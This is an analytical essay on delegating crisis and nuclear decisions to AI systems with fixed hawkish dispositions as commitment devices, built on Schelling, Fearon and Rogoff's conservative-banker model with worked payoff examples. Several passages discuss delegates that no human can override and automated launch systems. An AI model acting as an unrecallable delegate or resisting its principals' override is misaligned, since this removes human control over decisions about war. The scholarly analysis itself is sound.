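# Delegating crisis decisions to AI with a fixed disposition as a commitment device

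## How a delegate can commit a state in a crisis

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone whose aims differ from one's own to change what a rival does. The idea grew out of the study of bargaining, and economists later applied it to firms and central banks. In a crisis between states, the principal (the state or leader who hands over the decision) might pick a delegate who is hawkish (more willing to use force than the principal) or dovish (less willing). The rival then has to plan around the delegate's likely conduct rather than the principal's. An AI system could serve as this delegate if it has a fixed disposition, a leaning that someone sets before the crisis and does not intend to change during it.

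The proposal is largely theoretical. Most of the reasoning behind it is about human agents, and the closest real practices involve either human officers or machines that follow a simple rule.

### A threat the defender would not carry out

Suppose a rival is thinking of seizing a piece of territory that a defender holds. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Defender | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
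| Rival challenges, defender concedes | −40 | +40 |
| Rival challenges, defender fights | −100 | −60 |

The defender announces that it will fight if challenged. If the rival believed this, it would not challenge, since 0 is better than −60, and the defender would never have to fight. But the rival can work out that once it has challenged, the defender will concede, because −40 is better than −100. The rival therefore challenges and gains 40. War would hurt the rival enough to deter it, but the threat is not credible, meaning that the rival does not believe the defender will carry it out.

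If the defender hands the decision to a delegate who prefers fighting to conceding, and the rival knows this, a challenge would bring the rival −60. The rival therefore does not challenge, there is no fight, and the defender gets 0 instead of −40. This can work even if the delegate is not certain to fight. If the rival puts the chance of a fight at *p*, its expected payoff from a challenge is 40 − 100*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4.

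The defender takes on a risk in exchange. If the rival challenges anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the delegate, the defender ends up with −100 and not −40. With a delegate who always fights, the arrangement pays only as long as the chance of such a challenge stays below 40 per cent. (That both thresholds come out at 0.4 is an accident of the numbers.)

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, singled out threats of this kind, which the threatener has no reason to carry out before or after the event. The threatener does have a reason to bind himself to them, because he benefits from making the threat, not from carrying it out. Binding oneself in this way is called commitment, which means giving up a later choice, or making it less attractive, so that others change what they expect and do. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the ways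 of acquiring credibility into reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk. Delegation mainly reduces freedom of action. How firmly it binds the principal depends on the override, which is the principal's power to cancel the delegate's decision or replace the delegate during the crisis. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which only change the incentives. Delegation is a hard device if nobody can recall the delegate, and a soft one if the leader can dismiss the delegate but would suffer some political damage for it.

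### Schelling's commander

Schelling listed the "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation" among the common ways to make a harsh response believable. The rival has to notice the delegation and know enough about the commander to predict him. In one of Schelling's examples from the diplomacy of his day, South Korean troops were given access to prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own, which meant that others could no longer press their ally over the decision. In another, the mutual-defence agreement with Nationalist China partly served to let a government whose resolve was less in doubt decide whether to respond. A few years later, in *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling saw the same motive in proposals to let theatre commanders use nuclear weapons. This would substitute "military boldness for civilian hesitancy", or at least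 look that way to the enemy.

He also gave a numerical example, in which a player moves second, his opponent knows how he will reply, and he gets a payoff of 1. If the player irrevocably gives his move to a third party with different payoffs, the opponent's best choice changes and the player gets 5. Even if he has to pay the third party's share of 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3. The third party's preferences differ from the player's about the reply that matters, and the opponent knows this, but the third party has no special taste for conflict.

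Committing through a delegate differs from bluffing, in which a person misreports his incentives without changing them. Schelling gives the example of a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. Saying so proves little. But if he makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the claim becomes true, because any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. A delegate does the same for a state's claim about how it will act in a crisis.

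Signalling is more closely related to delegation. A state signals by taking a step that only a resolved state would take, from which the rival learns how resolved the state already was. Delegation can work even when the rival has nothing left to learn about the principal, as in the example above, where the rival knows exactly how soft the defender is. One act may both signal and commit, though. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) note that an explicit public threat exposes a leader to punishment at home for backing down, and that only a fairly resolved leader would accept that exposure. Similarly, a rival could infer from the appointment of a hawk that the state is now committed and that its leader was already resolved.

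An automatic rule also commits a state, but it leaves no room for judgement. According to Schelling, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks into Berlin. Such a rule ties one trigger to one response, whereas a delegate with a disposition has to decide whether a move is a challenge, how large the response should be, and whether the rival has begun to back down. That discretion is useful when events do not fit the rule, and it makes the delegate harder to predict. The Soviet Perimeter system combined the two, since its sensors and checks followed a rule but the last step fell to an officer in a bunker.

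Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a machine might commit a state more firmly than an officer does. Predelegation to commanders and hair-trigger alerts raise the risk of nuclear use, but barring a mechanical failure, someone still has to decide to launch and may be unwilling to do it. A computer doesn't take the consequences of launching into account unless its programmers have built that in. People still make some of the choices, because they design the system, switch it on and may be able to override it. The argument applies better to a simple launch program than to a language model, which learns from human writing and may have picked up some of the hesitation that the state was trying to remove.

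### Advising, negotiating and carrying out a response

How much a delegate commits the state depends on its role in the crisis. An AI system that only advises commits the state least. If the system recommends fighting, the leader still faces the choice between −40 and −100, and the rival knows this. Advice can commit the state more strongly if the leader would suffer for rejecting it, or if people have got used to following the machine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 Iraq war, killing both occupants. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. However, a rival would be unwise to count on such deference, and a state cannot easily promise it.

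A state can commit to its terms by delegating talks to a negotiating system that cannot change them. Schelling describes a buying agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot lawfully meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the seller cannot talk the agent into paying more. He saw something similar in American negotiators who work within limits set by Congress when Congress will not reconvene in time to change them. The equivalent for an AI negotiator would be a mandate that the government cannot widen during the talks. But the rival can still walk out, which returns the choice between conceding and fighting to the principal, and in the example the principal concedes.

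The full effect in the example requires a delegate that carries out the response, and it depends heavily on the human's role. With a person "on the loop", as Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines it, the system acts without waiting for approval but the person can stop it. A rival may gamble that the person will do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concludes that a commitment of this kind may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives states a reason to delegate more. For nuclear weapons, however, the official position favours human control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American statute and a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to that effect.

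### Three ways to fix the disposition

The most rigid method is a hard-coded rule. A programmer writes down the trigger and the response, and anyone who can inspect the code can predict what the system will do. But the rule doesn't settle cases the programmer did not foresee. It needs a definition of "challenge", and a rival can stay just short of it. A false alarm from a sensor also sets off the same response as a real attack.

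A government could instead give a general-purpose model a written instruction, such as to meet any seizure of territory with force. This takes little effort, and officials can read the text and argue about it. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that although people can communicate threats or norms to agents built on language models, it is unclear how reliably the agents will respond. A simpler problem is that whoever wrote the instruction can rewrite it during the crisis.

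Developers can instil a disposition more deeply through training, in which they adjust the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) until it behaves in a tough or a mild way across many situations. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists fine-tuning a system towards a substitute goal among the commitment techniques that AI systems might one day use, along with interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) that could let others verify the commitment. It deals with AI systems bargaining with one another, so applying it to states is an extrapolation. The trained behaviour may not survive in a crisis unlike anything in the training data. The owner can also still turn the system off, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives as an example of how a user can get round a commitment built into the weights.

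Models can differ in disposition without anybody having planned it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who had populations of language-model agents play a repeated cooperation game in which successful strategies passed to later generations. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those on GPT-4 began near 70 per cent and declined, and those on Gemini were often below 60. These models are old and the game had nothing to do with war, but the results suggest that a government that adopts an off-the-shelf model also gets a disposition, whether or not it chose one.

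### What has to hold for the device to work

The disposition deters the rival only if the rival can see it. In the example, a hidden hawk leaves the state worse off than no hawk would, because the rival expects a concession and challenges, and the two sides fight a war in which they lose 100 and 60. Schelling's house buyer likewise gains nothing from a bet that the seller doesn't know about.

The arrangement must also be hard for the state to undo, because a rival who expects the defender to find a way out will challenge. This is difficult to ensure, since both sides gain from cancelling the delegate's response after a challenge. Cancelling improves the defender's result by 60 and the rival's by 100. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer has a purpose and both parties have an interest in dissolving the commitment. He saw the same weakness in the buyer's bet,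 since the seller can offer the outsider a modest sum to release the buyer.

The delegate must also actually have the disposition that the government claims it has. If a government advertises a hawkish system that turns out to concede under pressure, it has been bluffing without knowing it. The opposite error may be worse, because a system more aggressive than its makers intended could fight over incidents that the government would have let pass. Both sides can study a human commander's career, but the evidence on a new AI system would come largely from tests.

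Finally, a useful hawk must reward the rival's restraint by leaving it alone, as well as respond reliably to challenges. Schelling wrote that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if an implicit promise of nondestruction goes with it. In the example, suppose the delegate also attacks with probability *r* when the rival has done nothing, with the same loss of 60 to the rival. The rival now expects 40 − 100*p* if it challenges and −60*r* if it holds back, so it holds back only if *p* is greater than 0.4 + 0.6*r*. If *r* is one half, the chance of a fight after a challenge has to exceed 70 per cent. If the delegate is as likely to attack without a challenge as after one, no value of *p* is high enough.

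### Existing practice and the four views

This kind of delegation has only partial precedents. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances, but to officers, not to AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people hand their play in a game to a pre-defined artificial agent. The handover seems to work as a commitment because participants cannot change course during the game, so emotional reactions to other people's moves have less effect. This is evidence that such delegation can bind people, though the experiments are very different from a crisis between armed rivals who might kill each other.

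Research on delegation in crises consists mostly of thought experiments and surveys. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) describes a hypothetical "Universal Schelling Machine" that could escalate a confrontation on its own. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz returned to the argument that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. But in their 2025 study, they wrote that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use and that their findings do not suggest that states should adopt such systems.

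People who accept the logic of the example can still disagree about what a state should do. Some would choose a hawk, because a rival that expects to meet force will not issue the challenge. Others would choose a delegate only somewhat tougher than the principal, because extra toughness adds less and less deterrence while making unwanted wars more likely. Those who favor a dove assume that the rival acts out of fear. Schelling thought that a nation close to having an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might do well to renounce it, if it could find a way, before a desperate enemy struck first. Still others would keep the decision with people, because they expect the errors of a delegate that nobody can recall to do more harm than its bargaining advantage does good.

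## The case for a hawkish agent

In the territory example, a hawk helps the defender because the rival never challenges. A hawk may also help when two states can divide what they are disputing, because a rival will offer more to a delegate that is more willing to accept war. If the rival judges the delegate correctly, the state gets a larger share without a war.

### What a tougher delegate wins in negotiations

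In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when both would be better off agreeing on terms beforehand. In his illustration, two players can divide $100, or either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth an average of $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that leaves each with more than $30. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

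More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let side 1 win a war with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c₁* and *c₂*. War is worth *p* − *c₁* to side 1, so it will refuse any smaller share. Side 2 would get 1 − *p* − *c₂* from war, so it will let side 1 have anything up to *p* + *c₂*. These limits are *c₁* + *c₂* apart, so there is room for a deal as long as war costs something.

The two sides could settle on any deal in the range. Suppose they meet in the middle, so that both gain equally compared with war. (The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing a surplus, gives the same answer here.) Side 1 then gets *p* + (*c₂* − *c₁*)/2, so it does better when its own cost of war is lower. A state can take advantage of this by sending a delegate who counts the cost as lower than it really is. The table shows the results when *p* is 0.5 and war really costs each side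 0.2.

| Cost of war as the delegate counts it | Least the delegate accepts | Most the rival concedes | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as the state) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | War, worth 0.3 |

Each reduction of 0.1 in the cost the delegate assigns to war gains the state another 0.05, until the delegate demands the most the rival would ever give. The best delegate makes exactly that demand. A tougher one finds no acceptable deal, so the state fights a war and bears its real cost. The state's payoff then drops from 0.7 to 0.3. This drop equals the two sides' combined war costs, because the best delegate was winning the state everything that peace saved.

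This is a strong argument for a hawk, because the rival has to deal with the delegate even if it knows that the government would have settled for 0.3. The method could also be cheap. Fearon lists the usual ways states back up claims of resolve, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and stationing forces abroad. Most of these cost money or create risks whether or not the rival gives way. If a delegate gets a settlement, the state pays little more than the cost of the appointment.

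How much a hawkish agent adds depends on who controls the bargaining. If the state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets 0.7 without delegating. If the rival makes the final offer, the state would get only 0.3 on its own, but 0.7 with a delegate at the edge. The device therefore helps a state most when its bargaining position is weak.

The kind of hawk the state appoints also matters. Fearon's cost terms measure the harm of war relative to the value of the prize, so a delegate who values the territory twice as highly as the government does would put the cost at 0.1. However highly the delegate values the territory, its cost of war stays above zero and the settlement stays below 0.6. To get more, the state needs a delegate who likes fighting for its own sake or gives victory more weight than defeat. Fearon set aside the first possibility by assuming that war is costly to both sides.

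### Why the edge is dangerous

To place a delegate at the edge, the state has to know how much the rival minds war. Suppose the rival's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and both sides learn which only after the state appoints its delegate. A delegate at −0.2, which would be at the edge if the rival's cost were known to be the average of 0.2, gets 0.75 from the high-cost rival but goes to war with the low-cost one. The state then averages 0.525, barely more than the 0.5 it would average without a delegate. A delegate at −0.1 reaches a deal in both cases, and the state averages 0.65.

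The state cannot solve this by asking, because a rival that expects a smaller demand if it sounds willing to fight will sound willing whether or not it is. Fearon showed that when such statements carry no penalty, they do not change the other side's demand, leaving aside cases in which it picks its demands at random. He also found that a state unsure of its rival's costs of war will often make a demand that carries some chance of war, provided that its own costs are not too large. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe the same trade-off in their survey *Causes of War*, where aggressive bargaining brings a large share if the opponent backs down and a risk of war if it does not.

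If the two sides agree on their chances of winning and are unsure only about each other's costs, there is one safe settlement. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, both sides prefer a division in proportion to military strength to war. A mediator could propose this division, which gives each side half in the example, without knowing anyone's costs. A delegate who counts the cost of war as slightly above zero would accept it, but a very tough one, who counts the cost as below zero, would rather fight. A state can therefore choose a fairly tough delegate and still keep this settlement available.

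### Negotiators, and delegates who can also fight

The calculation so far assumes that the delegate both negotiates and decides whether to go to war if the talks fail. Some of the economic literature studies agents who only negotiate. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied two parties who each choose a negotiator before the bargaining starts. In his leading case, both choose someone else unless their tastes are identical. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose.

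Jones's negotiators have no influence over what happens if they fail to agree. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, compared such agents with agents who also decide what their side does if talks fail. In his model, two nations each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Without an agreement, each spends too little on the public good because it ignores the other's benefit. Each nation's principal therefore appoints an agent to negotiate. If the talks fail, the principals decide the spending under "weak" delegation, and the agents decide it under "strong" delegation.

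A tough agent in this model cares less about the public good than the principal does. Under strong delegation, such an agent would contribute little if bargaining broke down, so the other side has more to lose from a breakdown. The other nation therefore agrees to contribute more, and the tough agent's nation can contribute less. This gives each principal a reason to choose an agent tougher than herself. Segendorff's numerical example has two identical principals.

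| Arrangement | Share of resources each spends on the public good | Payoff to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Agents only negotiate | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Agents also act if talks fail | 0.75 | 1.223 |

The stronger form of delegation gives one side more leverage, but when both sides use it, they end up worse off than if they had never negotiated, and they may still choose it. In a second essay, Segendorff let the principals decide how much power to hand over, and in equilibrium they handed over all of it.

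Segendorff's model is about public goods, where failed talks lead to underspending rather than war. The distinction still matters for an AI system that only negotiates, since the rival can walk out and deal with the government instead. The system's toughness then gains only what the rival would concede to avoid the delay. Tough negotiators have some effect in Segendorff's weak version because the principals do not reopen the talks after a failure, but a government in a crisis almost certainly would.

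### Leaders who want war more than their country does

The closest work on war itself is *Political Bias and War* (2007), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli. They measure a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. One with a bias of 3 gives the gains three times as much weight relative to the losses. The gains need not be money, and Jackson and Morelli mention glory, personal power and an easier re-election.

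In their model, a war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth. Write *B* for the leader's bias, *p* for the chance of winning, *w* for the country's own wealth and *v* for the rival's. The leader wants war if

*B* × *p* × *G* × *v* > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × *w*.

The left side is the expected gain multiplied by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one example, both countries have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, *C* is 0.1 and *G* is 0.4. The left side is then 20 multiplied by the bias and the right side is 30, so a leader wants war only if their bias is above 1.5. An unbiased leader expects a net loss of 10 from war and would pay up to that much to avoid it.

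These numbers also show how much a country can gain from a hawkish agent. Jackson and Morelli assume that the threatened country pays the smallest transfer that will keep the peace, which here is 20 − 30/*B*. The next table assumes that the rival's leader is unbiased.

| Leader's bias | Transfer needed to keep the peace | Result for the leader's country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +5 |
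| 3 | 10 | +10 |
| 4 | 12.5, which the rival refuses | War, worth −10 |

The edge is at a bias of 3, by the same reasoning as in the bargaining-range example. Here, though, the hawk only has to give more weight to what the country could win than to what it could lose, and doesn't have to place any value on war itself.

Whether a country wants such a leader depends on whether the two sides can make transfers. If they cannot, the only decision is whether to fight, and an ordinary citizen is best served by a leader who would decide as the citizen would. Jackson and Morelli find that if the two sides can make transfers and hold each other to the resulting peace, at least one country picks a biased leader in every equilibrium without war. When the choice in the example is between a bias of 1 and a bias of 3, one country picks the hawk and the other does not, because two hawks would fight. If one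 country can choose first, it takes the highest bias that still avoids war. This gives states a reason to choose first, and the same would apply to installing an AI delegate.

War becomes possible again when the size of the spoils is uncertain. Jackson and Morelli next suppose that *G* is either 0.4 or 0.6, and that the first country must choose its leader before anyone knows which. A leader with a bias of 2 always gets a transfer, of 5 if the spoils are small and 10 if they are large. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 if the spoils are small but goes to war if they are large. If war is worth −10 to the country, the leader with a bias of 3 has the higher expected payoff when the chance of small spoils is above 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, that leader's expected payoff is 8, against 5.5 for the other. The country would then choose the hawk knowing there was a one-in-ten chance of war, so the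 risk would come from a deliberate choice rather than a miscalculation.

The gain also depends on the hawk staying peaceful after the rival has paid. If nobody can enforce the peace, a transfer may make the country that receives it strong enough to want war anyway. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 raises the hawk's chance of winning from a half to three quarters and fails to prevent an attack, although a payment of 8 would have prevented it. A rival that foresees this may pay nothing and prepare to fight. Jackson and Morelli add that their version with enforceable agreements assumes some continuity of leadership, because a new leader might not keep an old bargain. An AI delegate that stayed in place through changes of government could have an advantage here, provided its disposition included keeping agreements.

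Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model to a leader who stays in office for a long time. They find that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war. When power is uneven, it might select a leader so aggressive that he or she eventually leads it into war. They suggest that badly disadvantaged rebel groups might select such leaders in a civil war. They also find that war sometimes comes only after a long delay, so a few peaceful years under a hawkish delegate would be weak evidence that the choice was safe.

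Choosing a hawk can therefore be rational, but there is little evidence that states have gained by doing so. Jackson and Morelli admit that direct evidence of transfers that prevented wars is hard to find, because historians have mostly studied the wars that happened. They cite cases such as the land-for-peace principle behind the 1979 treaty between Israel and Egypt, and they think their model fits some interpretations of North Korea's behaviour. These are examples of concessions, and of a leader who may have extracted them, but they do not show a country choosing a hawk in order to win concessions.

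### What a machine might add to a human hawk

If a hawkish agent is useful, a machine might seem to make a better one than a person. A government looking for a human hawk has to choose among the temperaments of the people it has, but it can try to specify a machine's temperament. Economists have studied a similar use of contracts in firms. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) describes an agent's pay scheme as a commitment device when others can observe it and nobody can reverse it. The objective that developers give an AI system could also serve as a commitment device, and in principle they could set it to whatever value the government wanted, such as −0.1 in the bargaining example.

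Developers would have to hit the target quite precisely, though. In the earlier case, the rival's cost is known to be 0.2. If the delegate's true disposition is equally likely to be 0.05 tougher or 0.05 milder than developers intended, and they aim at the edge, the tougher version goes to war and the milder one gets 0.675. The state then averages slightly under 0.49, which is worse than having no delegate. If they aim at −0.15, it averages 0.675. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Delegating Destruction* that there is very little real-world data on nuclear war for training a system. The same lack of data would make it hard for developers to check whether they had hit the target.

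A machine need not share an officer's reluctance to start a nuclear war that could kill him and his family. Schwartz and Horowitz liken an automated launch system to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. This advantage seems real, but it matters most for nuclear threats. An official who orders a limited naval strike from a distant capital is in little personal danger, so a machine's lack of fear adds less there. The rival's threats also would not frighten the machine, and a rival that cannot deter it has more reason to try to destroy or disable it.

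An AI system does not stand for election or hope for promotion. Having no career would make it more firmly hawkish if careers generally made people cautious, but Jackson and Morelli's account suggests that they can push leaders either way. A leader who would lose office after a defeat gives too much weight to the costs of war, while one who expects a wartime election to go well gives too much weight to the gains. Without a career, the delegate has neither distortion, so on this account it is neither hawkish nor dovish. The people who can switch the system off still have careers, and a rival may pressure them instead.

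**Speed.** The better argument for speed is that a machine that responds within seconds leaves little time to cancel the response after a threat has failed, when both sides would gain from cancelling it. But the hawk profits from a concession, which the rival needs time to make. A system that acts before the rival can offer 0.7 leaves the state with a war worth 0.3. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a city struck by a nuclear weapon would not. A sensible design would therefore be slow in the bargaining and fast only in the final response, though it could still respond too quickly to a false alarm.

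A government could put the same AI system in many posts, and a rival that had dealt with one copy would have a good idea of how the next would behave. That would give the state a reputation that no single officer could build. But identical copies also share their faults. Suppose a state faces ten crises, and any delegate has a 10 per cent chance of being too tough for a deal, which would mean war. With ten officers whose temperaments are unrelated, the chance of at least one war is about 65 per cent, but ten wars are almost impossible. With ten copies of one system, the chance of any war is only 10 per cent, but if one copy is too tough, all of them are. The government can withdraw the system after the first war only if the crises come one after another. Copies of a language model also may not behave alike, since their output depends on the situation and usually involves some randomness.

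A computer with these properties could remove the rival's doubt about whether the delegate would be willing to act in a crisis, but the rival might still expect the government to step in. Even perfect credibility would not be enough. In the bargaining example, the rival would rather fight than concede more than 0.7, so a machine that demands 0.8 and will certainly fight for it ends up in a war. Indifference to the costs of war also does not reassure the rival that the machine will leave it alone after it concedes.

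A machine has its clearest advantage over a human hawk in making nuclear threats, but a mistake there also does the most damage. Suppose that a war would do each side damage worth five times the prize, a modest figure for a nuclear war. The rival would then rather give up the whole prize than fight, and a machine that insisted on having all of it could raise the state's result from 0.5 to 1. If the rival refused, however, the state would end up with −4.5. Using the machine therefore benefits the state only if the chance of a refusal is below about 9 per cent. In the conventional example, where the damage from war is a fifth of the prize, a delegate that demands the most the rival would concede to avoid war benefits the state as long as that chance is below 50 per cent.

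## How much bias to choose, by analogy with central banking

In the bargaining examples, a very tough delegate was dangerous because the state did not know how much its rival minded war. Even a state that knew its rival perfectly would have a reason to limit the delegate's bias, because crises bring events that nobody foresaw when the state chose the delegate, and a strongly biased delegate responds badly to them. Economists studying central banks worked out how to weigh this drawback against the gain in credibility.

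### A promise the government will want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once houses are standing, protecting them is worth the expense. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. The government makes the best decision available at each step and still gets a result it did not want. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The defender in the territory example has the same problem, with the rival in place of the house builders.

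Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. A government that has promised stable prices therefore has a reason to allow some inflation once wages are set. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, and expected inflation rises until the government no longer gains by allowing more than people expect. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment as if the government had kept its promise and people had expected it to.

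Kydland and Prescott assume a government that knows how the economy works and takes the whole future into account. But people have already formed their expectations by the time it chooses, so it takes those expectations as given, even though its habit of choosing this way shaped them. Economic planning, they write, is "not a game against nature" but a game against people who think ahead. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics treats this as the key insight of their article.

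*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models this problem with simple losses and gains. If society's loss from inflation is half its square, and each unit of surprise inflation brings a gain of one, a government that chooses afresh each time sets inflation at 1. The public expects this, so society loses 0.5. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the loss is 0. If the public expected zero inflation and the government set it at 1, society would gain 0.5. This is the best of the three results, but it is possible only while the public is mistaken. Without a binding rule, the government would always take this opportunity, so the public does not expect zero inflation, and society gets the worst result, a loss of 0.5.

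Barro and Gordon's remedy is a rule. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that a rule needs only technicians to apply it, even if it prescribes a response to each kind of economic shock. Such a rule is the central-bank version of the hard-coded trigger and has the same weakness, because somebody has to list the shocks in advance.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

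*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes that instead of adopting a rule, society appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does, and leave that banker free to respond to events. Economists call such a banker "conservative". A simplified version of the model gives an exact answer to how conservative the banker should be.

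Let *π* be inflation, *πᵉ* the inflation that the public expects, and *y* output measured from its normal level. Society would like output to be *k* above normal, and its loss is

½[*π*² + *L*(*y* − *k*)²],

where *L* is the weight it puts on output. Output equals surprise inflation plus a shock *u*, so *y* = *π* − *πᵉ* + *u*. The shock averages zero and has variance *s*, which measures how much unforeseen events matter. The public forms its expectation first, the shock comes next, and the banker then sets inflation. The banker minimises the same loss but with a weight *M* in place of *L*.

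Once the expectation and the shock are known, the banker's best choice is

*π* = *M*(*πᵉ* + *k* − *u*)/(1 + *M*).

The public knows *M* and forecasts correctly on average, which makes expected inflation equal to *Mk*. Putting this back into the banker's choice gives

*π* = *Mk* − *Mu*/(1 + *M*) and *y* = *u*/(1 + *M*).

Average output is therefore zero whoever the banker is. A banker who cares a lot about output only produces more inflation, an average of *Mk*. But such a banker also cushions shocks better, because only a share 1/(1 + *M*) of each shock gets through to output. Society's expected loss is

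½[*M*²*k*² + *Lk*² + *s*(*M*² + *L*)/(1 + *M*)²],

and it is smallest when

*Mk*² = *s*(*L* − *M*)/(1 + *M*)³.

The left side is what society loses through higher average inflation if the banker is slightly milder, and the right side is what it gains because the banker responds better to shocks. If the banker is just like society (*M* = *L*), the right side is zero and the left is positive, so a slightly tougher banker would be better. If the banker cares only about inflation (*M* = 0), the left side is zero and the right is positive, so a slightly milder one would be better. The best *M* therefore lies strictly between 0 and *L*, which is Rogoff's result that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation. Rogoff proved this without solving for the weight, and Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling later found an explicit solution in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff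 (1985) model* (1995).

The next table sets *L* and *k* to 1 and compares four bankers.

| Banker's weight on output, *M* | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's loss if *s* = 1 | Society's loss if *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.53 (best if *s* = 4) | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| 0.31 (best if *s* = 1) | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.83 |
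| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

When the variance of the shocks rises from 1 to 4, the best weight rises from about 0.31 to about 0.53, so the banker should be closer to society's view. A stronger temptation to inflate lowers the best weight. If society wanted output to be 2 above normal instead of 1, with *s* still at 1, the best weight would drop to about 0.14.

### From inflation to backing down

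Each part of the model has a counterpart in a crisis.

| Central banking | Crisis |
|---|---|
| Inflation | How much the state concedes |
| Expected inflation | How much the rival expects it to concede, and so how hard the rival pushes |
| Output | Calm, or relief from the danger of war |
| Extra output that society wants, *k* | Extra calm that the government hopes to get by backing down |
| Shock, *u* | News that arrives during the crisis |
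| Society's weight, *L* | How much the government minds danger compared with conceding |
| Banker's weight, *M* | The same for the delegate, who is hawkish if *M* is below *L* |

In this analogy, the temptation to back down takes the place of the temptation to inflate. Only an unexpected concession reduces the danger, because a rival that expects a concession has already pushed hard enough to get it. A government known for giving way therefore faces more pressure and on average ends up no safer. With the numbers in the table, it concedes 1 on average, while the best hawk for *s* = 1 concedes 0.31.

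Now suppose bad news arrives, such as the rival's forces going on alert because their radar operators mistook a flock of birds for aircraft. For each unit of bad news, the government would concede another 0.5 to calm things down. The hawk concedes only another 0.24, so more of the danger remains. The state accepts this extra danger in return for the hawk's credibility, and faces it even if the rival has judged the hawk perfectly.

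A doomsday machine, meaning a device that retaliates automatically and that nobody can stop, corresponds to *M* = 0. It concedes nothing on average and nothing in response to news, so the full force of every shock turns into danger. In this model it is never the best choice if shocks matter at all, because a machine that gave way very slightly to bad news would lose almost no credibility and gain some flexibility. It can still be better than having no delegate. When *s* is 1, the state's loss is 1.00 with the machine and 1.25 if the government decides for itself, and the machine becomes the worse option only when *s* is above 2. Someone who favours a doomsday machine over human control therefore has to believe that little will happen in a crisis that its designers failed to foresee, and even then a moderately hawkish delegate would do better.

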